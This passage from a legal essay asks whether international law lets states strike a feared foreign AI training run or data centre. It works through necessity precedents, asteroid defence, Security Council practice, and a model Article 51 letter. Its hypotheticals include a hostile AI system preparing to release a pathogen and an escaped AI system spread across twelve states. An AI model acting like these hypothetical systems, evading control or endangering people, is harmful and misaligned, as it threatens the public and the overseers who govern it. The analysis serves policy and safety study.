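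Enforcement against foreign ships has been more controversial. In March 1995 Canadian patrol vessels fired warning shots and seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* outside Canada's fishing zone. Canada said this was necessary to stop overfishing of Greenland halibut. Spain and the European Union protested, and Canada eventually released the ship. Unlike the *Torrey Canyon*, the *Estai* had a working crew and a government that disputed the danger.

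The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell on northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris from its nuclear reactor over a vast area. Canada searched for the pieces with American help and complained that Moscow had given no warning of the satellite's return. It then claimed just over C$6 million, relying partly on the 1972 Liability Convention, which requires a state to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground even if it was not at fault. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Canada did not accuse it of an armed attack. Because the debris was on Canadian soil, Canada had no need to use force abroad, so the case provides little evidence of whether it could lawfully have done so.

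Chernobyl is more relevant, because the source of the danger was inside another state. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the outside world learned of the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout. Several governments reserved the right to claim compensation, but none formally claimed it, and none argued that necessity allowed it to intervene by force. That September, states adopted treaties on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance.

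Other states' restraint over Chernobyl isn't conclusive, because bombing a burning reactor would have spread more radiation and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons. Lithuania is perhaps better evidence. When it became independent, it inherited two reactors of broadly the same design at Ignalina. Its neighbours had good reason to fear another accident and could easily have defeated Lithuania militarily. Instead of using force, Sweden helped to pay for safety improvements, and the European Union made closing the reactors a condition of Lithuania's membership. The second reactor shut down at the end of 2009.

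A feared training run resembles the Ignalina nuclear plant in some ways. Foreign experts had identified a specific installation that could do enormous harm without anyone intending it, and the host state wanted to keep it running. The danger at Ignalina was much smaller and governments had far more time, so a state acting against a training run can reasonably say that waiting would be more dangerous. Even so, the case shows how governments have usually treated a dangerous foreign installation and what lawful alternatives to force can look like.

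### Asteroids

An asteroid on course for Earth is a clearer example of a danger without an attacker. Few lawyers have written about such impacts, and many of them relied on self-defence, mainly to justify using a nuclear device in space. Self-defence is a poor fit because a state that deflects an asteroid has not used force against another state, so it doesn't need an exception to the ban on force, though it may need an excuse for breaking other rules.

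The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which national space agencies plan responses to asteroids, set up a legal working group in 2016. The group completed a report in April 2020, and SMPAG (2021) published a summary through the United Nations. The summary does not mention self-defence. It lists three circumstances that might excuse an otherwise unlawful mission:

- distress, if there is no other reasonable way to save lives;
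- necessity, on the conditions in Article 25;
- consent, but only from states that have given it.

Nuclear devices are the main legal problem. The group concluded that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits its parties from setting off any nuclear explosion in space, even one meant to save the planet. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also bars states from stationing nuclear devices there, whatever their purpose. Necessity might excuse a breach, but only if the threat is "clearly and objectively established", nothing else would work, and the mission would not seriously impair other states' essential interests. The Security Council could authorise a nuclear mission despite these treaties if it found a threat to the peace. The General Assembly could recommend one, but that would not override a state's obligations.

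SMPAG's working group called several of its points tentative because there is hardly any state practice, but its approach is still a useful model. The group went through the ordinary rules one by one and looked for an excuse only where a rule prohibited the asteroid mission. It did not conclude that a danger to everyone suspends those rules. An adviser on AI can do the same but will face a much greater obstacle, because a strike on a data centre breaks the ban on force, whereas the asteroid mission breaks a treaty on nuclear explosions.

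A claimant might avoid that obstacle by arguing that the missile is aimed at a machine and not at the host state, just as the asteroid mission is aimed at a rock. Vidmar, in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity*, rejects the same argument about strikes on armed groups. He points out that states are territorial entities in international law, so force on a state's territory is force against that state even when its government is not the target. This seems right, because otherwise a state could bomb any factory abroad and claim that it had not used force against the host state.

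The legal case for using force is also easier to make against an asteroid than against an AI system, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit. In an exercise at the 2019 Planetary Defense Conference, an imaginary asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting Earth when players began to consider missions, the same as the acting state's estimate for the training run. The players sent a spacecraft past the asteroid and learned that it would hit the Denver area. No comparable mission could move the 10% estimate for an AI system to near certainty or almost zero. Tests might narrow the range, but experts would probably still disagree about what the results meant.

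The same exercise gives a claimant a good argument that requiring governments to agree before acting can lead to deaths when they fail to agree. The players could not agree on whether to send a nuclear device, even as a reserve. They used ordinary impactors instead, which pushed most of the asteroid off course but broke off a fragment 60 metres wide that hit New York.

Later work has not solved this problem. In early 2025 astronomers briefly estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further observations practically ruled out an impact. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) criticises the response to a recent alert as "a plan to make a plan", without clear responsibility for protective action. The Outer Space Institute also finds that planetary defence has no clear decision-making structure. SMPAG's *Terms of Reference* (2023) give its legal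 working group an advisory role, so the group cannot authorise anything. If governments have not decided who may deflect an asteroid that nobody owns, they are unlikely to have tacitly agreed on who may destroy another country's computers.

### The case for a narrow exception

The strongest example for an exception is a hostile AI system preparing to release a pathogen. Suppose it controls an automated laboratory in a host state whose government has collapsed, so nobody can consent to a strike. Investigators from several countries have seen the preparations and agree on the evidence. The building is empty, the release is six hours away, and a small bomb would destroy the pathogen without spreading it. The Security Council cannot meet in time, or a permanent member vetoes action.

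A rule that requires the acting state to stand by is hard to defend. The host state would lose a building, while millions of people, including its own, might live. The case has all the features that Ago described, and it is close to the *Torrey Canyon* case except that the object is on land. An exception could require the acting state to show an observable and nearly certain danger, ask the host state if there is anyone to ask, use the least force that would work, and pay for the damage. Most strikes that a worried government might want to carry out, including one on the feared training run, would not qualify.

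The history of the necessity plea weighs against this. In August 1914 Germany invaded Luxembourg and Belgium, and Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told parliament that necessity knows no law. When the International Law Commission debated Ago's draft in 1980, a member named Francis said he had at first doubted whether to include necessity, because states had abused it so badly. A study of past cases changed his mind. The Charter's drafters had dealt with that history by banning force and allowing a state to use it on its own authority only in response to an armed attack. A general exception for grave danger would again let each government decide for itself when its need was great enough to justify force.

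A supporter of the exception can correctly reply that governments also decide for themselves, at first, whether they are acting in self-defence, but an armed attack is an event that others can usually observe. The Court has said that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions (paragraph 51). If that state fires a missile, however, others can judge its claim only after the building is destroyed. A government facing a rival's AI project would also have strong commercial and military reasons to overestimate the danger.

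The conditions would probably weaken under pressure too. Once states accepted an exception for a pathogen six hours from release, someone would argue for one six days away, and then for an AI system that might design a pathogen next year. Lawyers have already stretched imminence in much the same way for self-defence. A narrow exception may still be possible, but this risk is a good reason to write it into a treaty with independent experts and fixed conditions, as states did for oil tankers in 1969, rather than leave its terms to the first government that needs it.

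### A data centre with people in it

A large AI data centre has technicians and guards at all hours, and if the host government values the project, soldiers and air defences may surround it. An attack on it might kill dozens of people who have done nothing unlawful. The host state has an essential interest in protecting them, which makes the condition in Article 25 about other states' interests much harder to meet.

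Britain could bomb the *Torrey Canyon* without fighting anyone, but a team that enters a guarded data centre must expect the guards to resist, and a missile may have to get past the host state's air defences. If soldiers of the two states exchange fire, an armed conflict has begun, and the law of war applies in addition to the Charter. Under that law, a commercial data centre is normally a civilian object, which neither side may attack unless the centre makes an effective contribution to military action. The danger that its AI might one day kill everyone does not obviously make the centre a military objective.

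A claimant will answer that 50 deaths are far fewer than even the company's own estimate of 8 million expected deaths. But this reasoning would justify nearly any number of victims, because no plausible death toll at a data centre comes close to 8 million. The law is cautious about such comparisons, as the plea of distress shows. It lets an official break a rule to save lives, as when a pilot lands without permission in a storm, but only the official's own life or the lives of people in the official's care. It also fails if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater danger.

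Germany's Constitutional Court considered a similar choice in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, even if the passengers would probably die anyway. They did not decide whether a pilot who shot down the plane would be punished under criminal law. One country's constitution does not govern relations between states, and many people would reach a different conclusion if the whole population were at stake. But the judgment shows how a legal system can refuse to authorise an act in advance and still leave open the possibility of leniency afterwards.

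The acting state could reduce the problem by warning the staff to leave. A warning would save lives and might persuade the company to stop, but it would also give the company time to move the model and the host state time to prepare its defences. Cutting the power supply from a distance might kill fewer people than a missile. It would probably still be a use of force if it destroyed equipment, though, and the same power lines may serve a hospital.

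### Unlawful but excused

Some lawyers would leave the ban on force as it is and deal leniently with a state that breaks it for a good reason. Vidmar defends a version of this view with a borrowed example of people who speed to a hospital in an emergency. The law can permit them to speed, which is a justification, or it can keep the speed limit and decline to punish them, which is an excuse. Vidmar prefers excuses for force that the Charter does not allow, because a justification encourages more people to break the rule. He would treat anticipatory strikes, humanitarian intervention and force against armed groups in states unable to stop them as illegal acts that necessity may excuse in extreme cases.

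His distinction is useful, but the essay does not deal with Article 26. If the ban on force is peremptory, a state cannot use Article 25 as either an excuse or a justification. Any leniency would then depend on how courts and other governments treat the breach.

There are precedents for such leniency. In 1949 the International Court of Justice condemned Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters, but called Albania's failure to do its duty an extenuating circumstance. It ordered Britain to pay nothing and held that declaring the operation illegal was sufficient satisfaction for Albania. In March 1999 Russia and others asked the Security Council to condemn NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which NATO defended as a response to the persecution of Albanians in Kosovo. The draft resolution failed by twelve votes to three. Vidmar recalls that Bruno Simma saw only a "thin red line" between the operation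 and legality. Antonio Cassese, another international lawyer, thought that NATO had clearly crossed the line but had been morally right to do so.

Those reactions depended on facts that other governments could check. Albania had failed to warn ships about the mines, and refugees were describing what had happened to them in Kosovo. A state that destroyed the laboratory six hours before the release could show the investigators' records and perhaps traces of the pathogen. The state that bombed the training run could show only its experts' estimate and the ruins of a data centre. Its allies might still protect it from condemnation, but their protection would reflect the alliance more than the strength of its case.

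Even if other states treated the strike leniently, the host state could demand reparation. More seriously, the strike would still be unlawful, so the host state could use force in self-defence if the strike was grave enough. It could not do so if the attacking state had a legal right to strike. The officials who ordered the strike might also be prosecuted for aggression in a court with jurisdiction, although the International Criminal Court's statute covers only manifest violations of the Charter, and a limited strike against a proven danger might not be one.

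An adviser whose government is determined to act should therefore not promise that others will forgive it. The adviser should instead recommend that the government state in writing that the strike would be unlawful, preserve the evidence for outside experts, set money aside for compensation and prepare for the host state to respond with force.

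## Taking the danger to the Security Council

A government that fears a foreign AI project can ask the Security Council to act without showing that anyone has attacked it. Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace", which can include a possible accident. The Council can also authorise force, which would make a strike lawful. But the states most likely to host a dangerous training run can also veto any resolution against it.

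### From a finding to force

The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". In a 1995 ruling in the *Tadić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal called it a political concept, limited at least by the Charter's purposes and principles. The Council doesn't have to wait until a danger is imminent, and nothing prevents it from treating a 10% chance of extinction as a threat to the peace. States can therefore cite such an estimate when asking the Council to act, even though it fits poorly under Article 51.

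Under Article 40, the Council can call for provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse, such as a pause in the training run while inspectors examine it. Under Article 41, it can order measures short of force, which members must carry out. It could order the host state to suspend the run, and other states to stop selling chips to the company and freeze its assets. Article 42 allows the Council to use force if it considers such measures inadequate, even if it has not tried them. The Charter's drafters expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal, but governments never made the necessary agreements, so the Council instead authorises willing states to use force, usually with the phrase "all necessary means".

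A resolution needs nine votes, and a permanent member can block it by voting against it but not by abstaining. In November 1990 the Council authorised force against Iraq by twelve votes to two, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining. In December 2021 a draft on climate change received the same vote count but failed because Russia, a permanent member, voted against it.

The Council can move quickly when its members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the same day. But the Council took 119 days to authorise force, and the feared training run will end in 90 days, so the acting state should go to the Council in the first week.

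The nearest precedents for AI concern nuclear technology and other weapons of mass destruction. In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and banned the supply of related equipment, although Iran had no nuclear weapon. The Council acted under Article 41 and did not authorise force. In Resolution 1540 (2004) it ordered every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A similar resolution could require every state to license large AI training runs and report escaped systems at once.

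These precedents are weaker guides for AI because governments had agreed for decades that nuclear proliferation was dangerous, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had inspectors in Iran whose reports the Council could use. The Council has no comparable inspectors for AI. It would have little help in choosing between the acting state's estimate of 10% and the company's estimate of 0.1%, and a member that wanted to do nothing could cite the lower figure.

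### Disease and climate change

The Council has often considered dangers other than armies and weapons, but it has done much less about them than its language might suggest. The table shows the main steps.

| Danger | What the Council found | What it asked or ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Non-military instability (summit statement, January 1992) | Economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources of instability "have become threats to peace and security" | Nothing binding |
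| Ebola in West Africa (Resolution 2177, 2014) | The outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | It called on states to send help and to lift general travel and border restrictions |
| COVID-19 (Resolution 2532, 2020) | The pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security | It demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days |
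| Climate change (draft, December 2021) | Nothing, because Russia vetoed the draft | The draft would have asked the Secretary-General to take climate risks into account and to report on them |

The 1992 statement came from the Council's first meeting of heads of state and government. Advocates of a wider role for the Council quote it, but the leaders went on to say that the UN's members as a whole should solve these problems through "the appropriate bodies", and did not claim that the Council should handle all of them.

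The Ebola resolution is the best precedent for a danger without an attacker. The Council adopted it unanimously and used the language of Article 39. But it did not cite Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that lets it compel states, and mostly urged them to act. Foreign soldiers went to West Africa to build clinics and carry supplies, with the consent of the governments there.

The wording on COVID-19 was weaker, even though the disease had spread to almost every country. "Likely to endanger" comes from the Charter's chapter on settling disputes peacefully and does not say that a threat to the peace exists. Despite the shared danger, the Council needed more than three months to agree on the text, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization.

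The Council could not agree even on a climate change draft that would have had little practical effect. Ireland and Niger proposed the draft, and 113 states co-sponsored it, according to *S/2021/990* (2021), a summary by the independent organisation Security Council Report. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) describes the draft as relatively modest. The draft would have improved the UN's analysis of how climate change affects unstable countries on the Council's agenda. The peace and security researchers De Coning and Krampe argue in *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council* that its main purpose was symbolic.

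Russia feared that the resolution on climate change would lead to unwarranted Western intervention (Goswami, 2021, *Russia blocks UN resolution on climate change fearing unwarranted western intervention*). India argued that global warming was chiefly a question of economic development (The New Arab, *Russia vetoes UN resolution on climate change as global security threat*). A state that hosts an AI company could easily raise both objections. It could say that the company is developing a useful product, and that calling the product a threat to the peace is the first step towards bombing it. A government that does want to bomb the product would find that last claim hard to answer.

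The Council seems never to have authorised force because of a disease, a natural disaster or climate change. It came closest in December 1992, when it found the human tragedy in Somalia to be a threat to the peace and authorised force to get food to starving people. But a civil war had caused much of the famine, and armed factions were obstructing the aid. In 1994 it authorised force to remove the military government of Haiti, which had overthrown an elected president but had not attacked another state. A claimant can cite Haiti to show that the Council may authorise force without an armed attack on a state. In both countries, though, the troops had armed people to confront. Authorising a strike on a company's data centre because of a possible accident would be new, although the Charter gives the Council enough discretion to do it.

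### What the permanent members have said about AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The permanent members spoke mostly about military uses, disinformation and the need for responsible development, according to the United Nations press summary *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an invited expert, warned of human extinction and suggested a Council working group on AI. Russia objected that the General Assembly was already discussing autonomous weapons and that duplicating its work would do harm.

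The United States convened a second meeting in December 2024 and South Korea a third in September 2025. Before the third, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that members largely agreed about the risks and opportunities of AI but not about the Council's role. The debate confirmed this. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, contains statements by all five permanent members:

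- The United States rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies. Its representative, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress.
- Russia said it was difficult to see how AI as a general topic fitted the Council's mandate. It also complained that Western states had too many seats. In the same speech it warned that a race to build AI without matching safety efforts could threaten humanity's future.
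- China called the Council's role in managing non-traditional security risks "indispensable".
- France thought the Council had a specific role, provided that it worked consistently with other UN bodies.
- Britain warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation, and welcomed new safeguards.

That December France joined Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in a statement on AI and the Council's responsibility for peace. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the four states took no position on how to govern AI.

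The meeting on 23 September 2026 dealt more directly with the danger at issue here. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France convened the meeting and argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The argument is careful because it ties AI to weapons the Council already regards as its business. It applies better to the hostile system that is preparing a pathogen than to a training run that might go wrong in some unknown way.

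Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, replied that governments could not ignore such warnings "because they are right", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke against technological blocs and "digital hegemony". China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and wanted international talks to proceed by consensus, according to a Chinese news report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

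None of the five seems to have asked the Council to find that AI, or any particular project, is a threat to the peace. The acting state could quote the warnings to the Council as evidence that its fear is reasonable, but not as evidence that the Council shares its view of the law. The American position is an especially serious obstacle. The day before the meeting, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

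These were general debates, however, and a government that opposes global rules might still vote to stop a particular disaster. The escaped system, for example, could attack any member's power grid next. The Council could order all 12 states where it runs to disconnect the machines at the same hour, which would be far more effective than 12 separate requests. Article 41 even mentions interrupting "means of communication". Such a resolution would need no agreement on how to regulate AI, and the permanent members would give up little by supporting it. Getting the Council to stop the feared training run would be much harder, because the host state would lose a valuable project and nobody has been hurt.

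### American and Chinese talks on AI incidents

The United States and China made some progress outside the Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz 2026) reports that before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

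A notification channel would be useful when a system has already done harm. If a Chinese military system malfunctioned and hit American air traffic control, a prompt admission of the fault from Beijing could keep Washington from treating it as a deliberate attack. The channel would be less useful for the training run, because nothing the host state would regard as an incident has happened yet, and reporting an accident does not commit a state to preventing one.

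Other states have no such channel. At the Council in September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman made a similar proposal. Governments could adopt such a system without deciding whether the Council has any authority over AI, which is probably why it has a better chance than most proposals in this field.

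### If the host state has a veto

The United States and China are the most likely hosts of a frontier training run, and each can veto a resolution against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, so the host state may still vote on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. If the host state has no veto, an ally that has one may use it on the host's behalf.

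Vetoes do not apply to procedural decisions, so nine members can still put the training run on the Council's agenda and hold a public meeting, where the host state would be under pressure to explain its safety measures. The acting state could also ask the Council to recommend under Chapter VI that both governments accept an independent inspection. The host state should then abstain as a party to the dispute, though permanent members have often avoided this rule by denying that there is a "dispute".

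A claimant may argue that states regain the right to protect themselves when the Council is blocked. Judge Jennings made a respectable version of this argument in the Nicaragua case. He thought it dangerous to define self-defence too strictly when the Council could not provide the protection the Charter had promised. But he was worried about forbidding "a forcible response to force", and his argument doesn't help the claimant here because nobody has used force in the training run case.

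The General Assembly has no veto, and since April 2022 it has held a debate after every veto in the Council. Under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace, it can also recommend collective action when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from doing its job. Nine members of the Council or a majority of the UN's members can call an emergency session at short notice. The Council called one in February 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly deplored the aggression by 141 votes to five, but Russia continued the war.

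Under Uniting for Peace, the General Assembly may recommend measures against a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but the resolution mentions armed force only for the last two. A feared training run is at most a threat. Even for an actual breach, many lawyers doubt that an Assembly recommendation can make force lawful when it has no other legal basis. A state that cannot satisfy Article 51 is therefore unlikely to gain a legal basis for force by going to the Assembly.

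The Assembly can also recommend that states stop selling chips to the company, as it recommended an embargo on strategic materials for China in 1951, during the Korean War. It can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but the opinion on nuclear weapons took about 19 months, and the training run will be over in three months. It would be much more sensible to ask the Court before a crisis whether a state may use force against a dangerous technology that nobody has used as a weapon.

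The Assembly has also created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI. In September 2026 the panel published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, so it can evidently examine a particular case within a couple of months. It has no power to inspect a laboratory. But if both governments gave it their evidence, undecided states would give its view of the gap between 10% and 0.1% more weight than the view of the acting state's own experts.

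### Reporting a use of force

If the acting state strikes anyway and claims self-defence, Article 51 requires it to report immediately to the Council. The Charter doesn't prescribe a form for the report, but it is usually a short letter from the state's ambassador to the President of the Council, and the UN circulates it as a public document. In the letter, the state typically describes what it did, invokes individual or collective self-defence, describes the attack and the attacker, and asserts that its force was necessary and proportionate. The Council seldom discusses these letters, and its silence doesn't mean it approves.

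An Article 51 letter cannot make an unlawful strike lawful, but it can weaken the legal position of the state that sends it. In the Nicaragua case, the Court gave special weight to statements in which senior officials acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own state (paragraph 64). By sending the letter, a state admits that it used force deliberately. If its legal argument then fails, the host state already has much of the evidence it needs.

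Other governments' replies matter because the letter also proposes a reading of the law. Under the ordinary rules on treaties, later practice can affect how lawyers interpret the Charter if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning. For customary law, the International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, provided that they were able to react and the circumstances called for it. Silence about one letter that few people noticed would not meet this standard. But a public claim of a right to bomb data centres on the basis of a forecast would plainly call for a reaction, and if governments said nothing, others might later cite their silence as evidence that they accepted the claim.

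A state that disagrees should therefore reply in writing, even if only briefly. It can sympathise with the fear, or privately welcome the destruction of the data centre, and still reject the claim of self-defence. The Council's reaction to the Osirak raid in 1981 made clear that its members rejected Israel's claim. After the American letter on Syria in 2014, by contrast, enough states stayed silent or spoke ambiguously that lawyers still argue about what those states accepted.

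### The letter about the training run

Suppose the acting state destroys the data centre on day 80, and its ambassador has to write to the Council. The table sets out the main sentences of an ordinary Article 51 letter, with blanks for the facts, and shows which sentences the ambassador could complete truthfully.

| Sentence in the letter | Can the ambassador truthfully complete it? |
|---|---|
| "On [date], my country's forces destroyed a data centre at [place]." | Yes |
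| "On [date], [attacker] carried out an armed attack on my country, killing [number] people." | **No.** There is no date, no attacker and no victim |
| "A further attack was imminent, because [attacker] had decided to [action]." | **No.** There was no earlier attack, and the company had decided only to train a model |
| "[Host state] was responsible for the attack because [reason]." | **No.** It licensed a company, and there was no attack to be responsible for |
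| "[Host state] was unwilling to stop the attack." | **No.** It was at most unwilling to stop the training run |
| "Our experts believed there was a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone." | Yes, but the letter should also give the company's estimate of 0.1% |
| "We first tried [inspection, negotiation, the Security Council], without success." | Only if the state really tried them |
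| "Our response was proportionate to the armed attack." | **No.** It can only compare the strike with the feared catastrophe |
| "We therefore acted in self-defence under Article 51." | It can make the claim, but the facts above do not support it |

Better drafting would not solve the problem. The ambassador could write "grave threat" instead of "armed attack", as Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty in effect does, but any competent reader would notice the change. Naming "the artificial intelligence programme of the host state" as the attacker would only raise the question of what the programme had done. More evidence about the danger would not give the ambassador an attacker to name either.

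To describe the strike accurately, the state would have to write that it acted to prevent an accident, that it knew of no one who intended the harm, and that it thought the right of self-defence ought to cover such a case. It would then be admitting that the present law probably does not. But only an accurate letter would let other governments accept or reject the state's real claim, and a state that wants the law to change has to say openly what change it wants. It should still expect most replies to be hostile, and the host state may already be preparing its own Article 51 letter, in which it can name both an attack and an attacker.

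The acting state could send a different letter on the first day of the training run. Article 35 allows any member to bring to the Council's attention a situation that might lead to international friction or endanger peace. The ambassador would need to make only true statements: that a company was training a system, that serious experts' estimates of the chance it would kill everyone differed by a factor of 100, and, if applicable, that the host state had refused an inspection. The letter could ask for a meeting within a week, a pause in the run and a review by experts from other countries.
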